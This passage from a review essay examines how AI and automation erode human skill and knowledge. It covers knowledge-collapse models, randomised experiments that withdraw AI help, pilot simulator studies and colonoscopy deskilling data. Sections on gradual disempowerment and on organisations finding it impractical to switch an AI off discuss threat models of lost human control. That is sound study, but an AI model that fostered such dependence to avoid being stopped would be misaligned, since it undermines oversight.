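Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a loss that people would suffer even while the AI was working. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to understand both the disease and the patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also produce a little general knowledge for everyone else, as when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. They get almost no reward for this contribution, so they decide how much to study based only on their own benefit. Once an AI gives them good advice about their case, they study less and add less to general knowledge.

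The pool needs constant additions because the world changes. If *X* is the precision of shared knowledge, then

1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + new learning) + drift,

where drift is the uncertainty that new diseases, products and so on add in each period. Take invented numbers, with *X* at 4 and drift at 0.05. In this model, an *X* of 4 means that people get the general part of a decision right 95% of the time. One unit of new learning per period keeps it there, since 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If people stop learning, they are right 84% of the time after five periods and 63% after twenty.

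A shrinking pool of general knowledge can shrink further because knowledge of a particular case is worth little to someone without general knowledge, so people study less. Whether the pool collapses depends on how sharply they cut their effort as the reward for studying falls. When the pool is almost empty, cutting *X* to a quarter halves that reward and reduces the learning needed to maintain the pool to a sixteenth. If people cut their effort by 4% for each 1% fall in reward, effort also drops to a sixteenth, which is just enough to maintain the pool. If they respond more strongly, they learn too little and the pool empties.

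When people respond this strongly and the AI is moderately accurate, shared knowledge has two stable levels, one high and one at zero. Which one a society reaches depends on how much it knew to begin with. More accurate AI raises the starting level needed to avoid a collapse to zero, and beyond a critical accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting level. If people respond less strongly, shared knowledge always settles above zero, but the more accurate the AI is, the lower that level.

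Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how much people reduce their effort when the reward falls. A 4% cut in effort for a 1% cut in reward seems unlikely in medicine, where a licence requires years of study whatever the AI can do. Acemoglu and colleagues make much the same point about professional standards. Such a large response seems more plausible for voluntary contributions. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow as suggestive evidence. However, people who post less might still be learning privately.

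In the model, the best policy is to make AI less accurate on purpose. A regulator would suppress personalised AI advice completely until people had rebuilt enough shared knowledge, then allow it up to a permanent limit on its accuracy. A society that still knew enough could skip the first stage. The policy looks very hard to carry out. Where collapse is a danger, the best limit for a very large community is more than 80% of the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain, so a regulator would have to know that critical accuracy quite precisely, and nobody has tried to measure it.

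The results also depend on the basic model's assumption that AI supplies no general knowledge. This is already wrong for mathematics, where AI produces new results that computers can check. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI adds discoveries, shared knowledge can no longer fall to zero, although it may still settle at a low level. If better AI also helps people pool what they know, this only delays the decline unless the improvement is fast enough.

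In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Real populations include older experts who teach and maintain knowledge as their main activity, as grandmothers do in many societies. AI advice doesn't remove their reason to do this, because they never did it for the private benefit that the advice replaces. Robbins points out that their contribution would work like the AI discoveries and keep shared knowledge above zero.

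With the invented numbers, this objection looks strong. If nobody else learns anything, and dedicated teachers supply only a tenth of the learning that used to maintain the pool, people still get the general part right about 76% of the time, indefinitely. But someone has to replace those teachers when they retire, and Bainbridge had the same worry about the first supervisors of automated plants. Robbins recommends creating senior posts for people who check and correct AI-generated knowledge, which would help if employers also kept a way for younger people to qualify for them.

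### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. Firms and governments respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, votes and consumer choices have less influence. People also have less reason to invest in their own skills, which makes it harder for them to take the work back.

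Changes in one area can weaken resistance in another. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from automated firms would have less reason to listen to workers who wanted those firms to automate less. At that point, nobody would be able to do the old work, and the people who wanted to bring it back would also have lost the means to insist on it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could eventually lose the expertise to dispute an AI's decisions while keeping their votes and formal authority. In this scenario, institutions bypass human judgment because they consider it too slow, and they get worse at exercising it each time. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a related loop in AI development. Developers often train models on human feedback, so overseers who can no longer judge an AI's work may teach later models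 to repeat its mistakes.

These arguments are about incentives, and none includes a measured rate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People have reacted to past technologies by organising against them, reinterpreting them or refusing them, and Jedlička expects such reactions to slow, redirect or reverse the spread of AI. For example, some manual services could stay open if enough customers demanded them. Jedlička also expects serious conflict, and uses historical cases to illustrate possibilities rather than to estimate their likelihood. The objection therefore makes a smooth transition to dependence less likely, but it doesn't show that people would resist in time.

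### Does dependence make stopping impractical?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe an organisation that has the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system, but finds it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. In their view, what matters is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, not whether they have a nominal right to do so. They add that dependence becomes disempowerment only if people permanently lose any realistic way of restoring their influence.

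The hypothetical claims office could stop using its software tomorrow, but 940 claims a day would go unprocessed. With two years' notice, it could first hire and train new clerks. If it needed 67 clerks in all, each of the four who still know the work would have to train about 16 others, which is a lot but feasible. The argument is therefore much stronger for a sudden stop than for a planned withdrawal. But people would want a sudden stop if they discovered that a system was doing serious harm.

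If the system stopped in all 20 offices at once, the offices would find it harder to cope, because none could borrow clerks or send its claims elsewhere and all would be hiring at the same time. Managers who expected this might keep a faulty system running because the backlog would be worse than the errors. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think this outcome is inevitable, since organisations can keep expertise and independent fallbacks, and rehearse switching to them. Their analysis is conceptual, so it cannot show how many organisations are already in this position.

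### Could people find the skills elsewhere, or relearn them?

One reply to all these arguments is that a skill rarely disappears everywhere. Some firms automate late, some countries can't afford to, and some people prefer to work by hand. The simulations by Park and colleagues partly support this. Their equations, which treat everyone as average, predict losses 46–152% greater than the simulations do, because some simulated people delegate little and stay skilled. At least one real organisation, an accounting firm, also recovered skills it had lost.

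This reply addresses the loss of non-automated options, because the surviving experts can work without the system or teach others to. How much they help depends on how many remain. If one office in 20 still had its 50 clerks, they could take over all of another office's claims only by abandoning their own, but over a couple of years they could train staff for many offices. Skill that survives elsewhere therefore protects better against permanent loss than against an outage next week. It also does not replace a missing form or a closed telephone line.

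AI might also teach people the skills it has displaced. It could write manuals from old records, set exercises and correct beginners' work, all of which would raise *α* or *ε* in the model. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did no worse on a later test without AI. This reply also addresses human ability directly, and it is most convincing for a planned withdrawal, when people can learn from the AI before they switch it off. In an outage, they would have only the lessons they had already printed. And if people want to abandon a system because its judgments are bad, they need another way to check what it teaches.

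### Substitute systems and specialisation

Competition between suppliers addresses a different worry, because customers can move to another company if theirs fails or raises its prices. They could also use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. An office that already has a copy can keep using it if the developer closes, and may get back to the full 1,000 claims a day much sooner than it would by training new clerks.

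These substitutes reduce reliance on one supplier but don't preserve non-automated options. Managers who feel safe because they have a second supplier may be quicker to let their last clerks go. Sienicki and Sienicki note that alternative suppliers can stop a failure from spreading only if they remain usable under the conditions that caused it. Two suppliers that rent the same data centre, for example, might both go down. Extra copies of a harmful process can also make it harder to stop.

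The remaining reply is that specialisation has always meant dependence. Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food or repair their own electricity supply, and are much better off than if they had to. Park and colleagues tested a version of this in a model where people have two skills and limited time. When AI took over one skill and people spent all the saved time on the other, their average capability rose modestly. When AI became good at both, people lost both. The model has only two skills, so it rules out people moving to a third.

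Specialisation is a good argument for accepting some losses, and it applies to non-automated options as well as to suppliers, but it doesn't bring those options back. Depending on machines also differs from depending on specialists. People who buy their food rely on farmers, who know how to farm and can teach others. If machines did all the farming and the last farmers retired, a society might eat just as well in an ordinary year, but in a bad year it would have no farmers to ask for help.

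## Experiments that take the automated help away

The models of society-wide dependence rely on guesses about how quickly people lose skill, or stop acquiring it, once AI does the work. Experiments can measure part of this directly by letting some people use an AI assistant, taking it away, and testing how well they manage alone. Some have found that people do worse afterwards, while others have found no harm or even a gain.

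### How the experiments work

In the usual design, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without automated help, then give everyone the same test without it. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally able and motivated at the start.

Researchers need the group without help because people nearly always do worse when help ends, and that drop shows only that the help was useful. Practice, fatigue and harder test questions also change scores, but they affect both groups, so the difference between the groups shows what the help changed.

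It also matters what the other group was doing. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a method for testing people who check facts with AI, and recommends comparing them both with people who practise without AI and with people who spend the time on something unrelated. Suppose the hypothetical claims office did this with its clerks for a month and got these invented scores:

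| What the clerks did for a month | Score before | Score after, without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processed claims by hand | 60 | 75 |
| Processed claims with AI | 60 | 65 |
| Unrelated work | 60 | 58 |

The clerks who used AI finished 10 points behind those who worked by hand but 5 points above their own starting scores, so they learned less but did not lose skill. Their scores would have to fall to show skill erosion, and fall further than those of the clerks who did unrelated work to show that the AI was the cause rather than ordinary lack of practice. The comparison with manual work is still the most useful one for judging the fallback, because without automation the clerks would have been working by hand.

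People may also score badly because they don't try. Researchers can partly separate effort from ability by counting skipped questions, timing the answers or paying for correct ones. Trattner also recommends using new questions and waiting before the test, since an immediate test may measure effects that soon wear off.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Each took about 15 minutes. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped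 11%. The gap in solve rates is 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores are spread).

Much of that gap may come from a mistake in how participants were excluded. To leave out people who could not do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone removed had scored zero on the test, the averages for all who started would be 54% without AI and 55% with it. Zero is an extreme assumption, but people who fail nearly all the practice problems would probably not do much better on the test, so the first experiment is weak evidence on its own.

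Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in the second experiment, with 667 new people. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and only those who got none right were dropped for lack of skill. This time the exclusions removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations. It was about the same among people who had solved all three easy problems. The difference in skipping was now small enough that it could be due to chance.

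The third experiment used reading comprehension questions and again tested its 201 participants beforehand. The AI group later answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for the control group. Because slightly more people were missing from the AI group's results, Liu and colleagues also compared the groups without the AI group's two lowest scorers, and still found a gap of 11 points.

Reduced effort explains some of this. In the reading experiment, the AI group attempted 92% of the test questions and got about 83% of those right, while the control group attempted 99% and got 90% right. If the AI group had also attempted 99% and still got 83% of those right, the gap in overall scores would have been about 7 points instead of 13. Nobody earned more for correct answers, so people had little reason to persist. Clerks dealing with urgent claims in an outage would presumably try harder.

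The rest of the difference is unlikely to be skill erosion, since adults do not forget fractions in ten minutes. The control group had had more practice, and one of the three test problems repeated one that everyone had seen a few minutes earlier, so people who had worked it out were better prepared than people who had copied the answer. Liu and colleagues did not retest anyone later, so the difference might have disappeared by the next day.

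### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied never-learning more directly by choosing something that none of their 52 programmers had used before. This was Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps programs written in Python do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz without it. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which would be 15 percentage points rather than 17.)

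The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably gave them useful practice. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

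| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 24% |

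The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway. People who turn down help are evidently not typical. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who had access to AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the test problems, against 77% for the control group, although neither group had any help.

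Control groups may also use AI despite instructions not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%. They then recruited elsewhere and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues used a weaker safeguard, asking people not to use outside help and requiring answers in fractions to discourage calculators. Cheating by the control group would make the harm from AI look smaller if it happened during practice and larger if it happened on the test.

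In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) compared ChatGPT with ordinary web search among 55 computer science students. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on three programming tasks, compared with 69% for those with web search, but they remembered less about the work. On a quiz straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot very little over those two days, so the ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with. The quiz mixed general programming questions with details of the tasks, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a student could not write another program.

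### Slower work and school exams

Measuring only accuracy can miss a loss of speed. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 adults logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some could exchange points from their score for hints. In the final round, people who had been offered hints for few points were as accurate as those who had never had hints, but they took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. At that rate they would finish about 18% fewer puzzles in an hour. In an office, a similar slowdown would mean less capacity to do the work when the automated system is unavailable.

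Wu and colleagues also measured everyone's starting level, and all three groups improved on average. The people with cheap hints therefore seem to have learned more slowly rather than lost skill, though the statistical evidence for a difference in improvement was weak. People offered more expensive hints asked for fewer and took only 87 seconds per puzzle at the end. These results are useful because Wu and colleagues set the prices at random, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers chose their own ways of working.

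The best-known school experiment, by Bastani and colleagues in 2025, involved roughly 1,000 high-school students. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse than the control group in a later exam without it. Trattner notes that a version that gave teacher-designed hints largely prevented the harm. The researchers again decided which kind of help students got, so the result is better evidence that the kind of help matters than any comparison of people who chose for themselves.

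### Experiments that found no harm, or a gain

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit from access to AI among 211 students at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI they liked, and about two-thirds of those did. On a quiz without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead of the control group's 49.5%.

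Both gaps are 0.27 standard deviations, because percentage scores on the second quiz were less spread out. A gap that size would move a typical student to about the 61st percentile. It amounts to a third of a question on the five-question first quiz and half a question on the ten-question second quiz. The students who had been allowed AI also wrote clearer and more relevant essays a week later without it, although the improvement in overall quality could be due to chance.

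Students allowed AI were also 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first quiz. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking accounts for at most about a third of the initial gain, and it would not explain why the students were still ahead a week later. A more likely reason is that they spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. AI did some of the drafting, and the quiz tested what they had read.

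In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a task closer to office work. Participants read a report about a struggling business and answered an email from an imaginary boss asking what had gone wrong and what to do. AI raised the scores of less educated people by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated people by 0.83. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. The less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than their control group. The more educated people who had used it scored 0.07 higher than theirs, a difference that could be due to chance.

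These results show no harm, but most of the advantage disappeared when the AI was taken away. On the main task, less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. In the follow-up, they scored slightly lower, though chance could explain that difference. The follow-up asked about the same business problem, so people may have been repeating a diagnosis that the AI had given them. Cruces and colleagues therefore describe the gain as "carry over" rather than learning. The experiment did not test whether the same people could diagnose a different business on their own.

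Trattner also cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues on a changing decision task, in which AI helped while it was available and had no detectable harm or benefit afterwards. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That average combines ordinary chatbots with systems built for tutoring, so it is a poor guide to what happens when staff use AI to get work done.

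### What could explain the different results

The results seem to depend mostly on whether the AI did the part of the work that the test later measured.

| Experiment | What AI could take over | What people later did alone | When | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solving fraction problems | Solve fraction problems | At once | 0.20 SD worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | Writing and fixing code | Explain code and find errors | At once | 0.74 SD worse |
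| Bergh and Vassar | Writing code | Recall the work | At once and after two days | 12–13 points worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explaining a topic and drafting an essay | Answer questions on the topic and write another essay | At once and after a week | 0.27 SD better on the quizzes |
| Cruces and colleagues | Diagnosing a business problem | Answer questions about that problem | At once | 0.07–0.17 SD better |

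(SD stands for standard deviations.)

The control group in the fraction experiments spent the whole session practising for the test, while Contractor and Reyes' control group spent about half its time writing, which was less useful for a quiz on facts. Timing does not explain the difference in results, because students with AI were behind after two days in one experiment and ahead after a week in another.

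The participants and incentives also differ. Middlebury students have high test scores, and the weakest quarter of them gained almost nothing. Contractor and Reyes rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets, and Cruces and colleagues paid people according to their performance, while Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same. People who expect a reward may pay more attention to the AI's responses. Among the people in Argentina who asked for a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher in the follow-up than those who finished quickly, although the two groups had done equally well with AI.

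The experiments that found harm are probably the better guide to how well a manual fallback would work, because clerks in an outage have to do the work the software normally does. Having learned more about insurance from its explanations would be of limited help. But the harm after a few minutes with AI was modest, and nobody knows whether it accumulates with continued use. People who did worse only because they had missed a warm-up could recover in an afternoon, but if they never learned the material, the gap would grow with every new procedure the software handled for them.

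### Pilots who had used automation for years

Most of these people were learners, or volunteers on an unfamiliar task, and they used AI for less than an hour. Researchers can't randomly assign experts to spend a career with or without automation, but they can switch the automation off and see what the experts still do well. Casner, Geven and colleagues did this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with a computer that follows a programmed route.

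The 16 pilots could still steer with the autopilot off and without the display that shows which way to move the controls. They went off course on only one of 48 assignments while arriving at an airport under these conditions. They strayed from their assigned speed on 15% of assignments, compared with 8% with the autopilot on. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight without the route computer. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one navigated without any significant error. Nearly all of them could operate the older radio navigation equipment, but they had lost the habit of checking where they were and working out what came next.

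Casner and colleagues also switched off the warning system and introduced faults into the instruments. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot noticed something wrong, but five did not check it against another altimeter, and all five flew to the wrong altitude.

This finding only partly fits Bainbridge's account, in which physical skills fade without use. It agrees better with a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who did not fly for four months kept most of their control skills but forgot procedures. An airline may therefore overestimate how well a pilot who handles the aircraft smoothly can fly without automation.

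Casner and colleagues tested only 16 pilots. If six of 16 make an error, the true rate among similar pilots could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 65%. The researchers also had no scores from before the pilots used automation, and no comparison group that had flown without it. All 16 pilots said they had once trained thoroughly in the older navigation method, so it is more likely that they lost the skill than that they never learned it, but the study did not measure how much they lost.

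Later simulator studies tested more pilots and were less reassuring about hand-flying. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 Airbus pilots fly an approach and landing, and found that performance depended on the pilots' practice and training. Haslbeck and Hörmann then tested 126 randomly selected pilots for *Flying the Needles* (2016). Practice predicted fine control of the aircraft better than total flying experience or years since flight school. They recommended extra training for long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month. *Stirring the Pot* also links fine control to recent practice, especially among long-haul pilots.

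In another test, described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?*, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five, although they believed they were still highly skilled. This result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Casner and colleagues, who counted an altitude error only if it exceeded 300 feet. Pilots can avoid errors that large and still fly less precisely than they used to.

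None of these studies randomly assigned pilots to automation, and long-haul pilots get little practice partly because they make so few landings. The studies are still better evidence of skill erosion than the experiments with students, because the pilots had already mastered the tasks they performed.

Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots everything else they needed: a simulator with working radio navigation equipment, charts, and a second pilot who carried out routine tasks on request. In the AI experiments, participants likewise had a question that one person could answer alone and permission to answer it by hand. An organisation may have none of these things when its system fails.

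## Field studies of professionals who work with automation

Casner and colleagues had to test their pilots in a simulator because switching off the instruments on a passenger flight would be unsafe. In colonoscopy, researchers can study unaided performance during ordinary work. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for polyps, small growths that include *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. During the examination, AI software can now mark anything in the picture that looks like a polyp. Doctors can still work without the software, and clinic records show how often they find polyps.

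### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy between 25 November and 14 December 2021. After that, the clinics used the software on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

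The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). This share is the *adenoma detection rate*, and doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, a range that allows for chance, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Park and colleagues based their forgetting rate for doctors on this result.

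After the AI was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether it was used, so doctors could not save the software for difficult cases. No similar rule ensured that the autumn patients, examined before the introduction, were comparable with the winter ones. Between the two periods, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which left the clinics free to take more people off their waiting lists. They did 795 of the examinations under study in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If the extra patients were less urgent cases, they may have had fewer adenomas to find.

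The patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the result barely changed. They did not know why 37% of the patients were having the examination, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk. They also had no comparison clinics without AI, so they could not tell whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway. For these reasons, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as an early signal in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

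Doctors also found adenomas less often in the 734 examinations with AI, at 25.3% compared with the earlier 28.4%. If the software helped and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen, unless the doctors had lost more skill than the software made up for. A change in the patients would explain both falls more simply. The fall in examinations with AI could also be due to chance.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. The 734 examinations with AI come to about 39 per doctor, not counting screening or the time doctors spent getting used to the software. Experts are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like after a few dozen such examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to decide without AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while the software was on.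 A doctor who has started waiting for the software to mark polyps might miss some without it, but could correct the habit quickly.

The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, accounting for about two-thirds of the overall decline, while the change among the 14 men was small enough to be due to chance. The women started with much higher rates, so some of their fall may just have been a return to normal after a good autumn. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, about as often as before, though there were too few to rule out a moderate change.

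In a published reply with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as checking blind spots. This shift would be harmless as long as the hospital made sure the doctors could still manage without AI. In their answer, Budzyń and two colleagues call their own study "hypothesis-generating".

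### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

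Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors it was 31.9%, then 39.5%, then 36.3%. Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant.

The apparent lasting gain in the inexperienced doctors' detection rate mostly reflects who did the examinations in the last phase. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations each in that phase, and two of these three had the lowest detection rates at the start. If every doctor had done the same share of the work as in the first phase, the group's final rate would have been about 30%, slightly below where it began. By the last phase, they also had more than a year of extra practice and fewer patients with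 inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors find fewer polyps. Either change could hide some loss of skill.

The table compares the two studies using odds ratios. The odds of finding something are the chance of finding it divided by the chance of not finding it, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds fell. The ratios adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced |
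| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Examinations before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 | 678 and 476 |
| What counted | Any adenoma | Any polyp of at least 5 mm, judged by eye | Any polyp of at least 5 mm, judged by eye |
| When "after" was | Days without AI, while AI was still in use | After AI was gone | After AI was gone |
| Rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% | 31.9% and 36.3% |
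| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The two results do not clearly conflict. For experienced doctors, both intervals include odds ratios from 0.76 to 0.90, which in Norway would mean a fall of about 2 to 5 percentage points. A simple test of the difference between the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.08, so chance could explain the difference. But the Norwegian result counts against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, because the Polish odds ratio of 0.70 is outside the Norwegian interval.

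Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might disappear once the software has gone. A short dip would barely change their averages, because the experienced doctors did about 174 examinations each in the last phase. If these doctors had found polyps in only 22% of their first 20 examinations and then returned to 28.3%, their average would have been 27.6%, which is close to the actual result. A short dip would matter little to a clinic that gave up the software for good, but it would affect every examination at a clinic that lost the software for one day.

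The choice of measure could matter too. AI mainly helps doctors find very small growths, and the Polish measure would detect any drop in alertness to these better than the Norwegian one. The experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Some doctors in the trial found the AI's alert sound disturbing.

A longer study in Japan also found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre with AI in half of its rooms. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that this was a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. (It also says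 that the Polish decline was worst among less experienced doctors, but every doctor in that study was highly experienced.)

Together, the Norwegian and Japanese results make it unlikely that doctors keep losing skill at the rate Park and colleagues calculated from three months in Poland. There is less evidence on whether doctors who train with AI fail to learn the skill in the first place. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better when they later worked independently, but it compared only six people, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

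### A year with radiotherapy staff

A loss of skill is harder to see in radiotherapy than in work measured by detection rates, because several different plans may be acceptable for the same patient. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied the first year of an AI planning system at a North American hospital group with five sites. The system proposes how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy organs, and staff review and adjust the proposal. The 42 participants were 15 cancer doctors, 12 physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

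Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. Some doctors and physicists thought their sense of what a good plan looked like was fading. Ehsan and colleagues call such changes "asymptomatic" because they did not show up in the hospital's performance figures and no errors had occurred. The dosimetrist's case shows how these changes could erode skills, since making the extra plans gave her practice even though they would not have reached a patient.

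By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In one workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. They managed it, but it took longer than it used to and they were uncomfortable. One participant said, "It's like I've unlearned some optimizations I used to know by heart". (The code beside this quotation belongs to a physicist in the list of participants, so it is unclear who said it.)

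The exercise shows that the dosimetrists could still produce a plan without the system, at least in a workshop. It is weak evidence that they had slowed down, because Ehsan and colleagues describe it as informal and compare the result with how long such plans used to take, not with a timed test from before the system arrived. The case may have been harder than usual, or the dosimetrists may have remembered being faster than they were.

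Interviews and observation are good for discovering changes that nobody was measuring and learning how they come about. They can't show how much skill people lost or how common the loss is. This study had no comparison hospital, and its participants were volunteers who spent a year discussing their skills with researchers. Partway through, the researchers added a display of colleagues' decisions and reasons, partly to discourage staff from relying too much on the AI, so the study doesn't show what would have happened without the display.

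Some staff found their own ways to keep in practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another ran a weekly bet for coffee on who could best predict the system's output. When a physicist argued for official practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Managers in Gan and Gan's model cut practice for much the same reason.

### What clinicians and executives believe

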